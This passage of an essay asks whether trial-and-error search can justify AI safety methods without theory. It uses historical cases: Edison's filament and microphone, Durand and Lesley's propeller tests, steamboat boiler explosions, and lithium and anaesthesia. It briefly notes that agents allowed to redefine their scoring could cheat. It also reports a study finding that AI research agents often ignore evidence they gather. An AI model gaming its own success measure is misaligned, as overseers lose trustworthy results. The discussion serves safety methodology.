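The division is not entirely clean, because anyone who leaves out a variable assumes that it can be ignored. No algorithm will discover that surface area matters from data that record only mass. An automated search for safety methods has the same weakness, because its users have already decided what counts as deception, even though they need no theory of why models deceive.

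### Does exploring justify anything?

The philosopher Jutta Schickore objected in 2016 that this work had described a style of experimenting without showing how it produces or validates knowledge. Philosophers who think science advances by trying to refute theories can agree that Ampère tried his needle in many positions, but they will ask how this helped *justify* his conclusions. Schickore found the notion of exploratory experimentation "too unspecific" to answer this.

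Beauchemin and Staley reply that the answer does not lie in features of the experiments themselves. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, some searches target particular theories of new physics, and others look for unexpected signals without assuming one. In both kinds of search, physicists use a great deal of theory and vary their procedures, but they have different aims and accept different risks of error. On this view, experimenters justify a result by repeatedly questioning whether their instruments, concepts and procedures are adequate for the purpose, and exploration requires them to assess the risks of error differently.

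That is a sensible account of good practice, but anyone who accepts it must also accept much of Schickore's argument. If criticism is what justifies a result, exploration alone does not justify it. The swimmer rule became trustworthy through ordinary testing, because in each new position the needle could have moved contrary to the rule and did not. Exploration supplied a rule worth testing and the concepts needed to state it. For a safety guarantee, then, a rule found by exploratory search would still need tests designed to break it.

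### Turning a search into an exploration

Exploration and selection by score can begin in much the same way, but exploration yields rules and concepts, while selection yields a winning candidate. The deception search by Chen and colleagues tried about 150 variations, far more than most human teams would, and recorded them, but it was not designed to find out what the score depended on.

The search also measured little about each candidate. A microarray measures thousands of genes in one sample, while a leaderboard reduces each trained model to a single number. Franklin would allow that an instrument that takes one measurement at a time can be wide if it cycles very quickly through many different ones. Karaca proposes that a procedure is exploratory if it extends the range of possible outcomes of an experiment. Beauchemin and Staley consider that criterion either ambiguous or trivial as stated,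 but it does identify something missing here. When the only possible outcomes are higher and lower scores, the search cannot register any other kind of surprise.

The most obvious addition is *ablation*, which means removing parts of a method to see which of them it needs. This is Steinle's search for indispensable conditions. Researchers have to do it carefully, because a part can seem unnecessary when another part does the same job. Suppose a method raises a model's score from 0.40 to 0.70 by combining new training data, a penalty for contradictions and a lower learning rate. If the new data and the penalty do the same job, the score might stay at 0.70 when either one is dropped but fall to 0.45 when both are.

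Testing every combination of n parts takes 2ⁿ runs. For ten parts that is 1,024 runs, or about three weeks on one graphics processor at half an hour each. Removing each part alone and then each pair takes only 55 runs, or a little over a day. Researchers would need to repeat the runs to average out chance differences, but this would still take little computing time compared with the original search.

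Failed trials could also help, if the record is fair. In *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, Feest and Devezer find that writing on psychology's replication crisis lets researchers report only the results they like as long as they label the work exploratory. They criticise this idea and understand exploration as a "carefully planned, systematic mapping of unknown spaces". Such a map also needs to show where nothing worked. A leaderboard search may save every failure and still produce a poor map, because agents concentrate on whatever did well early on. The sycophancy search, in which nearly every proposal followed the same published technique, is an extreme case. And if all the high scorers used both the new data and the slower learning, we cannot tell from their scores which of the two helped.

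Researchers would also have to vary the test conditions. A search normally holds these fixed so that the scores are comparable, so even a thousand runs don't show how a method's effect depends on them. Researchers could test the winner and several losing methods while varying the length of the conversation, the pressure from the user and the size of the model. They might find a rule such as "the method works until the user has objected three times". They might also find that the fifth-place method works under a much wider range of conditions than the winner.

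New concepts would be the hardest thing to get from such a loop. Perhaps a model that states falsehoods to please a user and one that does so to reach a goal need different training, much as Dufay's two electricities needed different names. If a search adds both kinds of falsehood into one score, nothing rewards separating them. Separating them would mean changing the score, and Chen and colleagues had good reason not to let their agents control scoring, since an agent that can redefine success can also cheat. So concepts probably have to be revised outside the loop, by people or a separate system examining the trained models' answers for distinctions that the score misses.

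None of these additions requires a theory of neural networks. A program could run the ablations and vary the conditions mechanically, and the resulting tables would contain some of the what-if knowledge that premise 3 requires. Premise 4 is therefore true of a loop that keeps only the winner, but not of empirical search in general. The obstacle is the rule for what to keep, which developers can change.

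### Whether research agents learn from their evidence

Better experiments are of little use if whoever runs them ignores the results. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues examined this problem in more than 25,000 runs by AI research agents (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, April 2026). They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran each model in two kinds of scaffold, the software that prompts a model, passes on its tool requests and returns the results.

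The tasks came from eight scientific domains. Some had a well-defined procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, while others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent had to identify unknown metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, heating the sample and watching for colours and precipitates, with a limited amount of liquid. In another, it had to work out the hidden wiring of a resistor network from measurements between pairs of points. The agents did well on the guided procedural tasks, but on the broadest versions of the ion task and of a task about identifying molecules, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

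To study the reasoning behind the scores, the researchers took a sample of the agents' written records and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. They then linked the steps in a diagram. A hypothesis that leads to a test and then to a revised belief forms a loop, while evidence that the agent never uses again is a dead end. On 25 records that people also labelled, the model agreed with them 95.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 92.6% of the time.

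| Pattern in the agents' records | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Agent gathers evidence and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| Agent states a hypothesis and does not test it | 53% |
| Agent revises a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Agent brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The choice of scaffold made little difference. In a statistical model of which runs succeeded, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues also started some agents partway through an earlier successful run. One or two borrowed steps improved results on procedural tasks, but on tasks that required hypotheses or long-range planning, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

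The 68% is the share of records in which the agent ignored evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored, and an agent has more chances to ignore something in a long record. The figure was highest, at 82%, on the procedural tasks, where agents performed best, and lowest, at 60%, on those where hypotheses mattered most. Ignoring an intermediate result may often be harmless when the procedure is already known. The labels also cover only what an agent wrote down, and the standard is an ideal of scientific reasoning that human laboratory notebooks might not meet either. Steinle's book opens with the biologist François Jacob's description of "night science", the hesitant, stumbling work that scientists later tidy up for publication.

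The numbers may not apply well to newer agents. The study's versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from August 2024 and September 2025, while the agents of Chen and colleagues ran on the later Claude Opus 4.8. One reason to expect the problem to last is that the stronger models in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues proposed more hypotheses and gathered more evidence than the weaker ones, but connected them in much the same way. However, three models are weak evidence for a trend, and Ríos-García and colleagues suggest addressing the problem by training models on the quality of their reasoning as well as on their answers. The agents of Wen and colleagues, which repaired their own failed training runs, were already learning from some of their evidence.

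The study's criticism of scoring by outcome applies to old and new models alike. An agent can reach the right answer while ignoring evidence against its hypothesis, and score the same as one that took the evidence into account. Developers who want to know whether a current agent learns from its experiments will have to examine how it works. For example, they could give it the same laboratory record twice, with a crucial result reversed the second time, and see whether it plans a different next experiment.

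## Edison, propellers and steam boilers: invention ahead of theory

The complaint that an experimenter gets results without reasoning is much older than AI. In October 1931, the day after Thomas Edison died, the *New York Times* printed remarks by Nikola Tesla, an electrical inventor who had once worked for Edison. Tesla said Edison would look for a needle in a haystack by examining one straw after another, and that "a little theory and calculation" would have saved him 90% of the work.

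Many useful devices, including the electric lamp, the aircraft propeller and the high-pressure steam boiler, were developed before anyone had an adequate theory of them. This seems to favour purely empirical search, but an inventor with no theory of a device may still have a theory of something closely related, such as the circuit it belongs to. In all three cases, a little related theory made a large difference to what trial and error could do.

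### Edison's lamp

When Edison began work on lighting in 1878, arc lamps already lit some streets and large halls. They make a continuous spark between two electrodes, which is far too bright for a living room. An incandescent lamp passes a current through a thin filament until it glows. Inventors had been making such lamps for decades, but the filaments soon melted, burned or broke.

The search for a better filament was as laborious as Tesla suggested. Edison began with platinum, which was expensive and hard to manufacture in the form he needed. In 1879 he got a carbon filament to glow for more than 13 hours. He and his assistant Batchelor then carbonised hickory, ginger root, pomegranate peel, palm fronds and jute boiled in maple syrup, and rejected more than 6,000 specimens, according to Edmund Morris's biography, quoted in Works in Progress' *Thomas Edison, tinkerer* (2023). They settled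 on bamboo and eventually made a bamboo lamp that lasted for hundreds of hours.

By then, however, Edison knew which electrical property the filament needed. The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti explains the reasoning in *The Technical Shaping of Technology* (1995). Edison wanted to replace gas lighting, so customers had to be able to switch each lamp on and off separately. Arc lamps were usually wired in series, one after another on a single loop, so one switch controlled them all. Lamps with separate switches need a parallel circuit, in which each lamp connects the two supply wires like a rung between the sides of a ladder. Every lamp then receives the same voltage, and the supply wires carry the sum of all the lamps' currents.

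Two formulas show why this matters. The power that a lamp uses is its voltage times its current, and the power that a wire wastes as heat is the square of the current times the wire's resistance:

lamp power = V × I

wasted power = I² × R

A 100-watt lamp draws 1 ampere at 100 volts but 10 amperes at 10 volts. If the supply wire has a resistance of half an ohm, it wastes half a watt in the first case and 50 watts in the second, which is 100 times as much. A wire with 100 times the cross-section would bring the waste back down, but it would need 100 times as much copper. Edison and an associate estimated how much copper a low-voltage system would need for a whole district and found that it would cost too much for them to compete.

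So the lamps had to run on a high voltage and a low current. Since resistance is voltage divided by current, the 100-volt lamp needs a filament of 100 ohms, and the 10-volt lamp needs only 1 ohm. Joseph Swan in England and others were experimenting mostly with low-resistance filaments, which could not have worked in the system Edison had in mind, however long they lasted. Vincenti calls the huge search for a filament a consequence of this reasoning.

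Vincenti says that he is presenting the logic with hindsight and that Edison reached it haltingly. Works in Progress places the idea in the middle of the filament work, after Edison had spent hours watching white-hot metal through a microscope. Edison was therefore experimenting and calculating at the same time, but on either account he had his requirement before he tried most of the 6,000 plant specimens.

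Theory could also mislead. Henry Morton, president of the Stevens Institute of Technology, called Edison's lamp a "conspicuous failure" because he thought that connecting more lamps would waste a lot of power. That would have been a good objection to low-resistance lamps. Edison is said to have read Morton's letter by the light of 84 lamps running more efficiently than Morton thought possible.

Tesla's claim that a little theory would have saved Edison 90% of his labour is hard to defend. Circuit theory ruled out a whole class of filaments, but it could not rank those that remained. Nobody in 1880 could have calculated how long a strip of carbonised bamboo would survive at white heat, or explained why it would outlast maple. Testing one material after another was a reasonable method for that part of the problem.

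### The microphone and the "etheric force"

Edison could also learn a general rule from his trials, as he did in his work on the telephone. In Alexander Graham Bell's telephone, the speaker's voice generated the electric signal, which was weak. Edison instead used a battery and let the voice control its current. The voice pushed a thin diaphragm against a piece of carbon, whose resistance fell as the pressure rose.

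An early version of Edison's carbon telephone transmitter had a short rubber tube between the diaphragm and the carbon. Edison replaced the tube with a metal spring, but the spring added a musical note of its own. He tried stiffer and stiffer springs to get rid of the note and noticed that speech became louder and clearer each time. The trend led him to try a solid piece instead, which worked much better than any of the springs.

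If Edison had only kept the best spring, he would have had a very stiff spring. Because he noticed how the result depended on stiffness, he could predict what would happen beyond the range he had tested. His explanation was slightly wrong. He concluded that the diaphragm did not need to vibrate at all, but it was vibrating too little for him to notice. This error did not harm the microphone, which telephones used for about a century.

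Two years earlier he had made a more serious mistake. In November 1875 he noticed sparks coming from the iron core of a vibrating electromagnet, and found he could draw similar sparks from nearby metal objects. The effect did not register on a galvanometer, which detects current, or on an electroscope, which detects charge. After trying many arrangements, Edison decided he had found a new force of nature and announced it as "etheric force".

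Elihu Thomson and Edwin Houston in Philadelphia argued that the sparks came from ordinary electricity reversing direction too quickly for the instruments to register. Edison dropped the subject. James Clerk Maxwell had published a theory ten years earlier that implied electromagnetic waves exist, and in the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz used sparks to produce and detect them. Edison had probably been producing radio waves without knowing it. More trials with the same instruments could not have corrected him, because he was misinterpreting their zero readings.

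### What Durand and Lesley varied

The spring experiments were a small case of *parameter variation*, which means changing a device's features one or a few at a time and measuring how it performs, when nobody can yet calculate the results. Engineers had used it since at least the 1750s, when John Smeaton tested model waterwheels. William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University applied it to aircraft propellers between 1916 and 1926, with support from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the American government's aviation research body. Their work is a central example in Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990).

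A propeller blade is a twisted wing that moves in a circle. Theorists of the time could treat each short slice of the blade as a small wing and add up the forces, but the results were too inaccurate to design with. Aircraft builders needed to know which propeller would suit a particular engine and aeroplane, but full-size trials were slow and expensive.

Durand and Lesley started with 48 wooden models, each three feet across. The most important feature they varied was the pitch ratio. Pitch is the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through air as a screw moves through wood, and the pitch ratio divides that distance by the diameter. They used three pitch ratios. They also used two options for each of four other features: how the pitch changed along the blade, the blade's width, its outline and the shape of its cross-section. Testing every combination took

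3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 propellers

This design can reveal features that work well only in combination, which an experimenter can miss by changing one thing at a time. Durand and Lesley tested each model in a wind tunnel and measured air speed, rotation speed, thrust (the forward pull) and torque (the twisting effort the engine has to supply). They published results for poor propellers as well as good ones, so a designer could see how performance changed from one shape to another.

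### How a model can stand in for the real propeller

Durand and Lesley's results for three-foot models would have been of little use without a way to apply them to a nine-foot propeller on an aeroplane. They could scale up the results by *dimensional analysis*, a method for working out how quantities can be related from their units alone.

Suppose that the thrust T of a propeller of a given shape depends on its diameter D, the number of turns it makes per second n, its forward speed V and the density of the air ρ. Thrust is a force, with units of kg × m / s². The only way to get those units from ρ, n and D is to multiply ρ by n² and D⁴. Any further dependence has to be on a quantity without units, and the only one available is V/nD, the number of diameters that the propeller advances in each turn. The same reasoning applies to the engine power P, so

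T = ρ n² D⁴ × C_T

P = ρ n³ D⁵ × C_P

where C_T and C_P depend only on the propeller's shape and on V/nD. Dimensional analysis cannot supply the values of C_T and C_P, and that is what the wind tunnel was for.

A three-foot model propeller that turns 30 times a second in a wind of 45 feet per second has a V/nD of 45 / (30 × 3), or 0.5. A nine-foot propeller of the same shape that turns 20 times a second has the same V/nD when it flies at 90 feet per second. Both propellers have the same coefficients, so the large one produces (20/30)² × 3⁴ = 36 times the thrust and needs (20/30)³ × 3⁵ = 72 times the power. An engineer can work this out without knowing how air flows round the blades.

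The method also requires far fewer tests. Trying ten values each of diameter, rotation speed, forward speed and air density would take 10,000 runs for each propeller shape. Dimensional analysis reduces the problem to a single curve, which an experimenter can draw from perhaps ten or twenty points.

The saving comes from a theoretical assumption that the list of relevant quantities is complete. The list above leaves out the viscosity of air and the speed of sound, which makes little difference for slow propellers. But when the blade tips approach the speed of sound, about 1,120 feet per second, the drag on them rises sharply and the coefficients no longer depend on V/nD alone. The model's tips in the example move at only 283 feet per second. No amount of testing at that speed would expose the problem, but an engineer who knew some physics would know when to expect it.

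Durand and Lesley also checked the scaling against flight tests. In 1924 Lesley measured five full-size propellers on a VE-7 biplane at the committee's laboratory in Virginia, while Durand tested matching models at Stanford. The efficiencies agreed closely, but the thrust and power in flight were 6 to 10% higher than the values scaled up from the models. Designers could tolerate this error once they knew its size.

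Working with the data also led designers to a more useful way of describing propellers. A designer usually knows the engine's power, its speed of rotation and the speed of the aeroplane, and wants to find the right diameter. V/nD is awkward for this purpose because it contains the unknown diameter. Designers later combined V/nD with the power coefficient so that the diameter cancels out:

C_S = V × (ρ / (P n²))^(1/5)

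A designer can calculate C_S from what is already known and then look up the best propeller. C_S was a new concept that came out of systematic testing, much as one would expect from Steinle's guidelines, but forming it required no change in the theory of air flow.

### Vincenti's model of engineering knowledge

Vincenti used cases like this to develop a general account of how engineering knowledge grows, based on the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of blind variation and selective retention. Engineers produce variations, select those that work and retain what they learn in drawings, tables, textbooks and habits. A variation is blind to the extent that nobody can foresee how it will turn out, so even one that an engineer chose for excellent reasons can be partly blind. On this account, Edison's lamp, Durand's propellers and an AI agent's training methods all involve blind variation, but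 they differ in how much the experimenter can foresee.

Engineers can select ideas directly, by building the thing and using it, or by what Campbell called vicarious selection, trying the idea on a substitute such as a model in a wind tunnel or a calculation on paper. Good substitutes let engineers reject far more ideas, at less cost and without risking lives.

A safety benchmark is also a substitute for real use, and a leaderboard selects systems by their results on that substitute. Vincenti's account shows that this kind of search depends on having reason to believe the substitute matches the real thing. Durand and Lesley had a physical argument that their model propellers matched full-size ones under stated conditions, and they then checked it by testing five propellers in flight. The 48 sets of measurements alone would have told them which model performed best in a Stanford wind tunnel,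 but not whether that result would hold in flight.

Durand and Lesley were also trying to produce design data rather than find a single best propeller. An aircraft builder could use their curves even for an engine they had not considered.

### Why safety devices did not stop boilers exploding

Engineers learned much about steam boilers by direct trial, and a failed trial could kill dozens of people. James Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because he thought the boilers would explode. After his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and economical. Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety, describes the explosions that followed in a 1992 paper (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). The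 US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097.

Engineers tried to prevent boiler explosions with safety devices. A safety valve opens when the steam reaches a set pressure. A fusible plug, made of lead or a soft alloy and set into the boiler, should melt and let the steam out if the metal around it gets too hot. According to Leveson, explosions kept increasing because engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler and had badly misjudged how people would operate one.

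Operators caused accidents from the start. In September 1803 a boiler exploded at Greenwich while the boy who normally ran the engine was away fishing. A labourer had shut the engine down without opening the safety valve, according to Richard Hills's account, quoted in the blog post *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005). Owners could also get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

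But a valve in perfect order could not have prevented every explosion. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

A typical boiler on a Mississippi steamboat was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron. At 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in the iron was 110 × 21 / 0.25, or about 9,200 pounds per square inch. If corrosion removed half the thickness, the stress doubled at the same pressure. The safety valve responded only to pressure, so the added stress did not open it.

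The best early record of causes comes from Edward Marten, the chief engineer of a British company that inspected and insured boilers. His *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) reprinted his 1866 count of 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. He could not assign a cause to 397 of the explosions. Of the other 649, he attributed 145 to worn or corroded boilers, 137 to excessive pressure from wedged or overloaded safety valves and other carelessness, 125 to faulty construction or neglected repairs, 119 to the collapse of internal tubes, and 114 to causes such as low water, which left the metal exposed to the fire.

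By these figures, excessive pressure caused only about a fifth of the explosions with a known cause. Marten thought boilers far more often weakened gradually until they could no longer bear their ordinary working pressure. He admitted that many of the assigned causes were probably wrong. His record also includes only boilers that exploded, so it cannot show how many explosions the valves prevented.

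Fusible plugs were meant to deal with overheating, but they could fail. Steam could squeeze out the part of the alloy that melted first, leaving a remainder that melted only at a higher temperature. Plugs could also deteriorate in use, and Farm Collector shows one whose filling had oxidised into a crust that would not melt. Testing a new plug in a workshop would not have revealed this.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

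Without a good explanation for boiler explosions, people invented bad ones. The explosions were so violent that many engineers could not believe steam pressure alone was responsible. One popular theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Another was that when the water in a boiler had run low, fresh water pumped into the very hot steam would flash into vapour at enormous pressure.

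In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, to investigate. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how a team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache experimented on boilers between 1831 and 1836, and even blew some up in a quarry. They found that water did not decompose into its gases in a boiler, and that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. They also found that the more water they injected into very hot steam, the further the pressure fell.

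These experiments directed attention to the strength of the boiler and the condition of its metal. They also helped explain why explosions tended to follow low water, a pattern river engineers already knew. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the fires kept burning. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. An engineer could learn from experience alone that low water was dangerous, but the explanation showed why an independent pump would help.

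The new knowledge spread slowly. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and many people on the rivers never heard of it. A government report with long extracts from it came out in 1849, in 10,000 copies. As late as 1866, a jury in Leicester blamed an explosion on decomposed steam, though according to Marten the cause appeared to be a manhole that had weakened the shell.

### What trial and error achieved on the rivers

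*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) uses boilers to illustrate a general claim that when technology gets ahead of its science, risk and accidents increase until the science catches up. Casualty totals, which do not allow for the growth in travel, make the early steamboat era look like a long failure that science and regulation finally ended. On the western rivers, passengers and crew travelled about 50 million miles in 1825 and nearly 2.8 billion in 1860.

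Langlois and colleagues give yearly rates that take this into account. Averaging them over longer periods produces the following figures.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–30 | 54 | 390 |
| 1831–40 | 18 | 183 |
| 1841–50 | 9.7 | 87 |
| 1851–52 | 6.7 | 100 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 28 |

Steamboat explosions per mile fell by about 80% between the late 1820s and the 1840s, though the earliest rates are rough because they depend on a handful of explosions a year and on estimates of mileage. Few river engineers had read the Franklin Institute's report by then, so it can't explain much of the fall. Most of it probably came from what the historian Louis Hunter called "plodding progress", the many small improvements that boilermakers, mechanics and crews made as they went along. Trial and error made steamboats much safer per mile,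 but people continued to die while the engineers learned.

Regulation had mixed results. A federal law of 1838 required inspections but did not specify what inspectors should look for, and boat owners paid the inspectors $5 per inspection. Langlois and colleagues found that this law had no measurable effect. The law of 1852 set up a proper inspection service, licensed engineers, limited the working pressure and required a locked safety valve. Using a statistical model, Langlois and colleagues estimate that there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 without the 1852 law. The actual rate was 2.2. The model cannot fully separate the law's effect from that of the independent pumps and better water gauges that boats were adopting at about the same time.

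Langlois and colleagues think much of the law's effect came from its yearly hydrostatic test. An inspector filled the boiler with water and pumped it up to one and a half times its working pressure, so a boiler working at 110 pounds per square inch was tested at 165. The inspector didn't have to know whether corrosion, poor iron or bad riveting had weakened the boiler, because any of them could make it leak or burst. Cold water stores little energy under pressure, so a boiler that failed the test did not explode.

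This is an empirical test, but simple mechanics connects its result to conditions in use. More pressure puts more stress on the metal, so a boiler that holds at 165 pounds should hold at 110 if nothing else has changed. But the boiler might corrode during the following year, or its plates might overheat when the water ran low, so the law also required an adequate supply of water and an inspection every year.

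Knowing what caused boiler explosions saved lives only where people acted on it. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, according to Leveson's paper in IEEE PSES. Engineers in both countries had access to the same science, but Britain had enforced high standards for boilers, while the United States had left most boilers on land unregulated. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) reports that progress with pressure vessels was largely empirical for many decades, as designers and operators learned from accidents.

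### How much theory was enough

None of these engineers had a complete theory of the device they were working on. Edison could use Ohm's law to work out the right resistance, but not to choose bamboo. Durand and Lesley could use dimensional analysis to scale up a propeller, but not to find the best blade. Boiler inspectors could rely on a simple relation between pressure and stress, but couldn't predict where a particular plate would crack. They learned the rest by trial and error, which reduced the steamboat accident rate for decades with very little help from science.

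This supports a modest reading of premise 3. Engineers justifiably extended results to untested conditions, using theories that covered only one aspect of the problem. They needed a reason to think that a particular relation would continue to hold, and some idea of when it would not.

Automated searches for safety methods do not yet have much of this kind. Chen and colleagues did something like Lesley's flight tests when they tried their methods on larger models, but they had no equivalent of V/nD, a quantity that must stay the same for a result on a small model to apply to a large one. There is also no known scale for deception that works as pressure does for boilers, by which a model that stays honest in a severe test can be expected to stay honest in every milder situation. A model might resist an aggressive user and still deceive a polite one who offers it a different reason to lie.

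## Relying on what works without knowing why

Edison, Durand and the boiler inspectors each had some theory to help them extend their results beyond what they had tested, but doctors have often had less. For decades they have given drugs to millions of people without knowing how the drugs work, sometimes while believing an explanation that turned out to be false. If they were right to do so, premise 3, that only understanding can justify extending a claim to untested conditions, looks too strong.

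### Lithium and ether

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium salts had calmed ten patients with mania. He had been looking for a poison in the urine of manic patients, and he used lithium mainly because it helped uric acid dissolve. Guinea pigs became placid when he injected them with it, so he tried it on people. His theory about a poison was never confirmed, and the guinea pigs may have been ill from too much lithium.

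Much better evidence came from Denmark in 1970, when Poul Baastrup, Mogens Schou and their colleagues published a trial with 84 patients who had taken lithium for at least a year. They assigned the patients at random either to stay on lithium or to switch to dummy tablets, and neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew who was taking which. Over five months, 21 of the 39 patients on dummy tablets relapsed, while none of the 45 on lithium did. If lithium had made no difference, the chance that all 21 relapses would fall in the dummy group by luck is

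(39/84) × (38/83) × … × (19/64) ≈ 0.000000002

or about one in 500 million. Psychiatrists still do not agree on how lithium steadies mood.

Surgeons adopted anaesthesia without a controlled trial, because nobody needed one to see the effect. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a tumour from the patient's neck, and hospitals in Europe were using ether within months. About 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found a rule that covers most anaesthetics. The more easily a substance dissolves in olive oil, the less of it an animal needs:

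pressure needed × solubility in oil ≈ constant

For nitrous oxide the product is about 1.04 × 1.4, or 1.5. For halothane, which is more than a hundred times as potent, it is about 0.0075 × 224, or 1.7.

For most of a century, researchers believed, probably wrongly, that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics interfere with a firefly protein that contains no fat, at about the same concentrations that anaesthetise animals. Most researchers now think the drugs act directly on proteins in nerve cells. The rule that drugs which dissolve better in oil are stronger anaesthetics also has limits that the membrane theory did not predict. Longer alcohol molecules follow the rule only up to about a dozen carbon atoms, after which they stop working. Anaesthetists who believed the theory could still put patients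 to sleep and have them wake afterwards, even though their explanation was probably wrong.

### Why doctors can rely on such drugs

Medical AI has revived the question of whether knowing that something works is enough to justify relying on it. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, contrasts two answers. On the Validation View, a doctor may use the output of an unexplained AI system if the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor must also have an explanation of why the system produced that output.

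The best argument for the Validation View is that medical theories have often been worse guides than trials. For decades, surgeons removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because they believed that taking more tissue would stop a cancer from returning. Trials showed that patients did as well with smaller operations. Many researchers expected large doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A to prevent lung cancer, but a trial in the United States stopped early because people taking them were developing more lung cancer and dying sooner. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most began with an explanation of why they should work. When people only partly understand the causes, accuracy can therefore matter more than an explanation. If one scan reader finds 90 of every 100 tumours and an unexplained one finds 95, a hospital that chooses the first because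 its doctors can follow the reasoning will miss five more tumours in every 100.

Defenders of validation can also argue that the pneumonia model correctly rated patients with asthma as low-risk, provided they received the usual care. On this view, the mistake would have been to use the model to decide who needed that care, since nobody had tested it for that purpose. This is a good answer, but defenders who give it concede a lot to premise 1, because they are recommending that an unexplained system be used only for tasks on which people have checked it, rather than extending a claim about it to new tasks.

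Every new patient is still to some extent an untested case, but doctors have several reasons to trust lithium, and the first is randomisation. Patients differ in age, severity and many things that nobody has thought to measure, and random assignment spreads those differences roughly evenly between the groups. A large gap in relapses must then come from the treatment or from luck, and the figures rule out luck.

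Doctors also control the dose. They usually aim for 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles of lithium per litre of blood, and signs of poisoning become common above about 1.5. One of Cade's early patients died of lithium poisoning, before doctors routinely tested lithium levels in the blood. After a drug reaches the market, regulators keep collecting reports of side effects, because a trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a rare side effect.

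Finally, people can usually notice the harm and stop it. A patient with too much lithium develops a tremor or starts vomiting, and an anaesthetist who sees a patient's breathing weaken can turn down the vapour. This does not always work. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, who was 15, died within minutes of inhaling chloroform to have a toenail removed.

Holm does not think validation is enough when doctor and patient decide together. Suppose an opaque system recommends removing both breasts and lists the side effects. The patient will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, and she lacks what she needs to choose if the doctor can only reply that the system is usually right. Holm accepts that the doctor may still have good reason to think the system is right. This objection about consent therefore leaves open whether a record of reliability can justify a belief.

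### Evidence that a mechanism exists

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that a causal claim in medicine normally needs both evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect, such as a correlation in a trial, and evidence that some mechanism connects them.

A trial that Leonard Leibovici published in 2001 shows why correlation might not be enough. He took the records of 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections, chose about half of them at random, and had someone say a short prayer for that half, four to ten years after they had been in hospital. The patients in the prayer group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and the differences were statistically significant. Hardly anyone concluded that prayer can change the past, since no known process could carry an effect backwards in time.

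Critics of the thesis reply that doctors were right to accept ether long before they knew how it worked. But Russo and Williamson require only evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Lithium meets this requirement because it enters the blood, reaches the brain and changes the chemistry there, whatever the later steps may be. On this reading, the thesis is much weaker than premise 3, and a doctor can satisfy it without being able to answer many what-if questions.

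The details matter more when doctors treat people unlike those in the trial. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, went on sale in Britain in 1980 under the name Opren. Its trials had mostly enrolled adults under 65, but many people with arthritis are older. In August 1982 British regulators suspended the drug after reports of 61 deaths, mostly of elderly patients whose livers and kidneys had failed.

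Older patients cleared the drug much more slowly. For someone taking regular doses, the average amount in the body is

dose per hour × half-life / 0.693

where the half-life is the time the body takes to remove half the drug. At 600 milligrams a day, a patient with a half-life of 30 hours carries about 1,100 milligrams. Some elderly patients had half-lives of around 100 hours, so on the same tablets they would carry about 3,600. A doctor could have predicted this without knowing how benoxaprofen relieves arthritis, provided that somebody had measured how quickly old people get rid of it.

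Doctors do not know how lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys handle it much as they handle sodium and retain it when sodium is scarce. In the late 1940s, some Americans on low-salt diets used lithium chloride as a salt substitute, and several died. Doctors now use what they know about the kidneys to warn patients taking lithium about low-salt diets and dehydration, including patients whose circumstances no trial covered.

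The makers of benoxaprofen could and should have run a trial with older people, as a supporter of the Validation View would say. This reply is less useful for alignment, because developers cannot safely create some of the conditions that matter.

### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers have developed a general defence of relying on opaque computers. It starts from Paul Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. Large computer simulations are opaque because nobody could check every step in a lifetime. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast.

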